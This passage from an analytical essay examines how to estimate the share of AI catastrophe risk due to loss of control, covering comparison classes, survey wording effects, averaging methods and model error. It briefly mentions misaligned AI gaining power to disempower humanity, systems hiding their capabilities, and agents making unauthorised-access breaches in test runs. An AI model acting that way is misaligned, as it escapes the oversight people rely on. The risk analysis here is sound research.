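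STPA doesn't estimate how likely this failure is or show which repair to make first. Murray and colleagues argue that decisions need numerical estimates. Aviation regulators, for example, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can enforce that limit with a list of hazards. Numbers also let people compare risks and find mistakes. A model that predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage must be wrong somewhere if yearly records show no change.

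The last argument is weaker for loss of control, since nobody can check a probability for 2070 against yearly records. But safety measures still need to be compared, and the two approaches can work together. In the example above, halving the monitor's misses to 5% would lower the total only from 19% to 14.5%, while letting reviewers examine every action independently would lower it to 1%. STPA is needed to find the faulty connection, and a calculation is needed to show how much more fixing it would reduce the total than improving the monitor would.

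Murray and colleagues' method could represent such a connection, because it arranges events in a network where one cause can affect several others. But for simplicity, their cyber models leave out steps that would create dependencies. In their STPA analysis, Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple control loop, leaving out groups of interacting agents and systems that improve themselves. They also don't address alignment, and they regard it as an open question whether STPA would work for AGI.

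## Why the shares are hard to estimate

Engineering models need probabilities for their parts, and for loss of control these come from people's judgement, much as they do in surveys. The results therefore depend heavily on choices that have little to do with AI, such as which past events an analyst uses for comparison or how many entries a questionnaire has.

### The choice of comparison class

Forecasters who have no record of an event often start from a comparison class, a set of past events that resemble it. They look up how often the outcome occurred in that class and then adjust for what is different this time. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) did this for human extinction caused by AGI. Four of the classes gave the following averages for a fifty-year period.

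| Comparison class | What the number measures | Average | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | Extinction among animals may have different causes |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention ends humanity | 3.9% | The result depends heavily on a starting assumption |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | It extrapolates from far smaller incidents |
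| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | AGI could pursue goals, unlike an asteroid |

The highest average is about 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes.

The effect on shares can be just as large. Suppose an analyst puts extinction through misuse of AI at 1% and takes the figure for loss of control from one of these classes. Loss of control then makes up 87% of the total with the species class and 0.5% with the known threats. The choice of outcome also matters. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the fraction of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

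The historical record can settle little, as the class of earlier inventions shows. No invention has ever ended humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore used a standard statistical rule that estimates the chance for the next invention as 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) after n threatening inventions without an extinction. With 81 inventions this gives 0.61%, his lowest figure for the class. Another common rule, 1 ÷ (n + 2), gives 1.2%, twice as much from the same history. The record is evidence against high rates, since humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving 81 inventions if each had a 5.5% chance of ending it. But the record can't distinguish well between 1% and one in a million, and it is biased because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

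People also disagree about which comparison fits. A reader of the forum version, *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, suggested that humanity's position may be more like that of the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* arrived than that of mammoths, because those species competed with *Homo sapiens* for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff thought the extinction rate for that class was very unclear, but the suggestion led him to give the species comparison more weight.

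Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another until both are arguing from intuition again. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which classes a high or low number depends on. Analysts can show this dependence by publishing a result for each class instead of one blended figure.

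### The number of entries on a list

Even people with the same evidence may give different probabilities if a questionnaire divides the possibilities differently. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When people compare A with B,

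judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Splitting an event into parts tends to raise the total probability people assign to it, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, participants estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Something similar may explain why AI researchers gave a higher median probability for catastrophe from loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general.

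Craig Fox and his colleagues studied a related effect, partition dependence, in which people who are unsure tend to start from an equal split among the options they have in mind and then adjust too little. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in 2003 by wording the same question in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so an equal split gives Sunday 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, which gives it 1/7. Participants' answers leaned towards the starting point suggested by the wording.

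Suppose an expert with unlimited time to think would give loss of control a share of 40%, but in practice gives an answer halfway between that and an equal split among the listed entries. One questionnaire lists loss of control as a single entry beside four other types of AI catastrophe, and another splits it into five scenarios.

| Questionnaire | Loss-of-control entries | All entries | Share from an equal split | Expert's answer |
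|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for loss of control | 1 | 5 | 20% | 30% |
| Five entries for loss of control | 5 | 9 | 56% | 48% |

The 2020 survey of safety researchers could have this problem. Three of its six options involved loss of control, so an equal split across the six would give those three a combined 50%, which was the median answer. But many individual answers were far from equal, so respondents weren't just dividing by six.

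Chains of steps have a similar weakness. Someone who knows nothing about four safeguards might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes disaster about 6% likely. But the same person could instead split the probability equally among the chain's five possible endings (one of the four safeguards stops the disaster, or none does), which makes disaster 20% likely. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) likewise argues that in a layered model of AI risk, indifference implies a higher probability of disaster than it might first seem to.

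The share assigned to loss of control can depend on how many entries it has in the list that respondents see. Researchers can measure this effect by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups, but they can't remove it by finding the right number of entries, because no list is neutral. If the share rises from, say, 30% to 48% when loss of control has more entries, they should report both figures.

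### Ways of averaging uncertain opinions

Carlsmith's chain uses a single probability for each step, although people's answers for some steps differ enormously. An essay by Alex Bates, which won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest according to Schukraft, uses the whole range of answers instead. Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums and blogs where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times.

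Low answers affect the product more than high ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% can't raise this. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, but around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk from out-of-control AGI is probably low, but that if it isn't, it may be far higher than the usual estimates.

The same 5,000 results have very different averages.

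| Average | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Median | About 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which can then be converted back into a probability.

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying one average answer per step. The gap comes mostly from the choice of average. One commenter pointed out that because the computer picks the answer to each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products should be about the same as the product of the steps' arithmetic means. Including the full range of answers therefore doesn't lower the arithmetic mean. The 18.7% is higher because it comes from multiplying geometric means of odds, and the 1.6% is lower because it comes from taking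 a geometric mean at the end.

Another commenter argued that decisions should rest on the arithmetic mean. Suppose a player's chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead the player to turn down a good bet. The geometric mean is easier to defend when equally informed people estimate the same quantity and their answers differ mainly through random error. One participant quoted a researcher who knew of two large tests in which the geometric mean outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median.

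Like the bow-tie simulation, the method treats the inputs as independent, and Bates acknowledged that it is very sensitive to links between them. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together instead gives an arithmetic mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of 2.3%. Extreme answers affect the result even more. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The multiple-stage objection also applies to this method.

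The choice of average can also change the shares. In this invented example, five forecasters estimate the risk from loss of control and from all other AI catastrophes. Each share in the bottom three rows comes from the two averages in its row.

| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Loss-of-control share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
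| Forecaster C | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Forecaster D | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Forecaster E | 40% | 3% | 93% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **12.5%** | **3%** | **81%** |
| **Median** | **2%** | **3%** | **40%** |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | **2.7%** | **2.6%** | **51%** |

The arithmetic mean suits a funder who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right and wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible. D and E, the two most worried forecasters, largely determine it. The median of the individual shares, 33%, better reflects what a typical forecaster believes. If researchers publish every answer, readers can choose the average that fits their purpose.

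Averaging estimates also hides what people meant by their numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the two estimates reinforce each other and combine to 32% (1 − 85% × 80%). If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other. That leaves a weight of 3% (15% × 20%) on catastrophe and 68% (85% × 80%) on no catastrophe, so the combined figure is 3 ÷ 71, or about 4%. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

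### Mistakes in the model

Better averages don't help if the model itself is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this problem in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, using arguments that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. A calculation may show that the chance of disaster is tiny, but it holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all correct. The full probability is

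P(disaster) = P(argument is sound) × P(disaster if it is sound) + P(argument is flawed) × P(disaster if it is flawed).

When the calculated risk is very small, the possibility that the calculation is wrong can add more to the total risk than the calculated figure itself. The lowest risk estimate in the public reviews of Carlsmith's report was 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, that possibility alone contributes 0.05%, which is 2,500 times the reviewer's figure.

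The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose a model gives a 90% risk but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 74%.

Errors in a model can also distort the shares, because they rarely affect every branch equally. One essay allowed either alignment or catastrophe to happen first, instead of assuming a fixed order, and this reduced the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third. If loss of control had contributed 5 percentage points to a total risk of 10%, this change would lower its share from 50% to 40%.

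An analyst can't use the model itself to calculate the chance of such an error. Separate teams could build models with different structures and compare how much their estimates differ. This would miss any mistake all the teams share, but it would reveal more than varying the inputs to one model, which is how the bow-tie preprint got its narrow interval.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of catastrophe may lead people to prevent it, and it is then hard to tell whether the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Before the year 2000, companies and governments repaired a great deal of software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

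Suppose a forecaster thinks the danger from AI is equally likely to be serious or slight. A serious danger means a 20% chance of catastrophe, which safety measures would reduce to 5%. A slight danger means a 1% chance with or without the measures. If governments adopt the measures and no catastrophe follows, the probability that the danger was serious falls only from 50% to 49%. Without the measures, it would fall only to 45%. Years without a catastrophe therefore provide little evidence about how serious the danger was.

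Publishing an estimate of a share can also make it out of date. Suppose loss of control and other causes each contribute 5 percentage points of risk. If the estimate prompts measures that remove 2 points from loss of control, the share from loss of control falls from 50% to 38%. A forecast can increase the danger too, for instance if a government hears that a rival will race to build AGI and starts racing itself.

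Forecasters can reduce the confusion by giving separate probabilities for a future in which people respond and one in which they don't, as the 2025 Delphi study did with its two scenarios. Records of near misses also help. For example, Hugging Face's detection of the OpenAI agents left evidence of both what the agents tried and what stopped them.

### The case for and against numbers

The shares are still worth estimating, partly because numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters had only called the risk "serious" or "small", nobody would have known that they disagreed mainly about what follows a trillion-dollar disaster.

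Numbers also allow analysts to rank measures. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose comparing them by

(risk without the measure − risk with it) ÷ cost.

The method uses the absolute reduction in risk so that the starting level counts. Forecasters would be asked to imagine that a government adopts the measure immediately, which separates the measure's effect from its chance of passing.

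Nobody can check such an answer, because the world without the measure never happens. Karger and his co-authors suggest scoring teams on how well they predict each other's median answer instead, which gives feedback within days. They cite earlier research in which this method often produced forecasts as accurate as those from people asked to predict the real outcome. They admit that teams could agree because they share misconceptions. They also think that forecasters who can predict only one to five years ahead could still save many lives by helping governments make small, timely changes.

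Critics worry that people will trust an exact-looking number more than they should. A foundation that split $100 million in proportion to the shares in the table of five forecasters would spend $81 million on loss of control if it used the arithmetic mean and $40 million if it used the median, even though the forecasts are the same in both cases.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters especially when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some people than others, as with limits on releasing open AI models. The essay doesn't object to forecasts as academic work and accepts that they may help companies and other private decision-makers.

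The objection is most convincing against laws that impose large burdens on people who doubt the risk. It is less convincing when a foundation is choosing between two grants, because any choice implies some view of their relative value. Some measures, such as the limits on access that Stix and colleagues recommend, don't require an estimate of the shares.

Lohn's narrower objection is that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in the case of AI. The 250-fold gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters could, mathematically, exist even if both groups saw equally strong evidence for catastrophe. Suppose both groups give that evidence a weight of 0.0005, but the sceptics give the evidence against catastrophe a weight of 0.4995 and the concerned group gives it 0.0015. Dividing the weight for catastrophe by the sum of both weights gives a probability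 of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. Lohn thinks the real groups probably also differed about the evidence for catastrophe, but a policymaker who saw only the two probabilities couldn't tell whether they did.

### Evidence that could arrive sooner

Some evidence would change estimates of the total risk without affecting the shares much. Faster progress in AI, for example, could make both takeover and misuse more likely. To learn about the shares, researchers need evidence that changes the estimate for one branch more than for the others.

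Karger and colleagues propose an "evidence ratio" for choosing forecasting questions. It is the gap between forecasters' average estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", divided by the typical spread of estimates after each answer. Their example question is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. Their illustrative probabilities imply a 13.4% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 if it does and 1.4% if it doesn't. If forecasters typically differed by 4 percentage points after each answer, the ratio would be 3. For a question about who will win a baseball championship, it would be close to zero. The same method would work for the loss-of-control share if forecasters estimated that share after each answer.

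Containment is a promising subject for such questions. In Bates's simulations, one of the clearest differences between low-risk and high-risk worlds was whether a misaligned system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The non-experts in the survey put the chance that people could not stop a misbehaving AI system at about one in two, while the experts put it at about three in four. This gap accounted for nearly all of the difference between their overall estimates.

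In a realistic exercise, defenders could try to find and shut down a capable AI system in a closed copy of a company's network. If they repeatedly failed, the estimated risk of loss of control would rise, but estimates of misuse by people who control their systems would change much less. Repeated successes would be weaker evidence, since later systems may be more capable or may hide what they can do.

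Incident counts could help too, if companies reported them consistently. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs is useful partly because it includes the total number of runs as well as the number of breaches. Repeating the search on later models, with the same definitions and similar tests, would show whether unauthorised access was becoming more common. A comparison with serious misuse would need similar counts for that. Even then, the causes of small incidents might be a poor guide to the causes of catastrophes.

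### Rankings that do and don't depend on the share

An analyst who can't estimate the share precisely can still ask how large an error would change a decision. In an example with invented numbers, the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and three measures cost the same and are certain to go ahead.

| Measure | Loss-of-control catastrophes prevented | Other AI catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|---|
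| Monitoring of AI agents | 20% | 8% |
| Emergency drills | 5% | 10% |
| Screening of DNA orders | 0% | 25% |

If s is the loss-of-control share, monitoring lowers the total risk by

10% × [s × 20% + (1 − s) × 8%].

With a share of 50%, this is 1.4 percentage points. The other results follow in the same way.

| Loss-of-control share | Monitoring | Drills | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 points | 0.90 points | 2.00 points |
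| 50% | 1.40 points | 0.75 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 1.76 points | 0.60 points | 0.50 points |

Monitoring beats drills in every row. The two would be equally good only if

s × (20% − 5%) = (1 − s) × (10% − 8%),

which gives a share of about 12%. An analyst who thinks the share is somewhere between 20% and 80% can therefore recommend monitoring over drills without settling on a number.

The choice between monitoring and screening is much less certain. Screening is nearly twice as good if the share is 20%, but monitoring is more than three times as good if it is 80%. The two are equal at 46%, a few points below the 49% from the 2023 scenario tree and the 50% from the 2020 survey. A slightly different list of scenarios or a different way of averaging the same survey answers could change which one comes out ahead.

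The effectiveness figures are uncertain too. If monitoring prevented only 10% of loss-of-control catastrophes instead of 20%, it would beat drills only if the share was above 29%, and screening only if the share was above 63%. At a share of 50%, monitoring would still be better than drills but would now be worse than screening.
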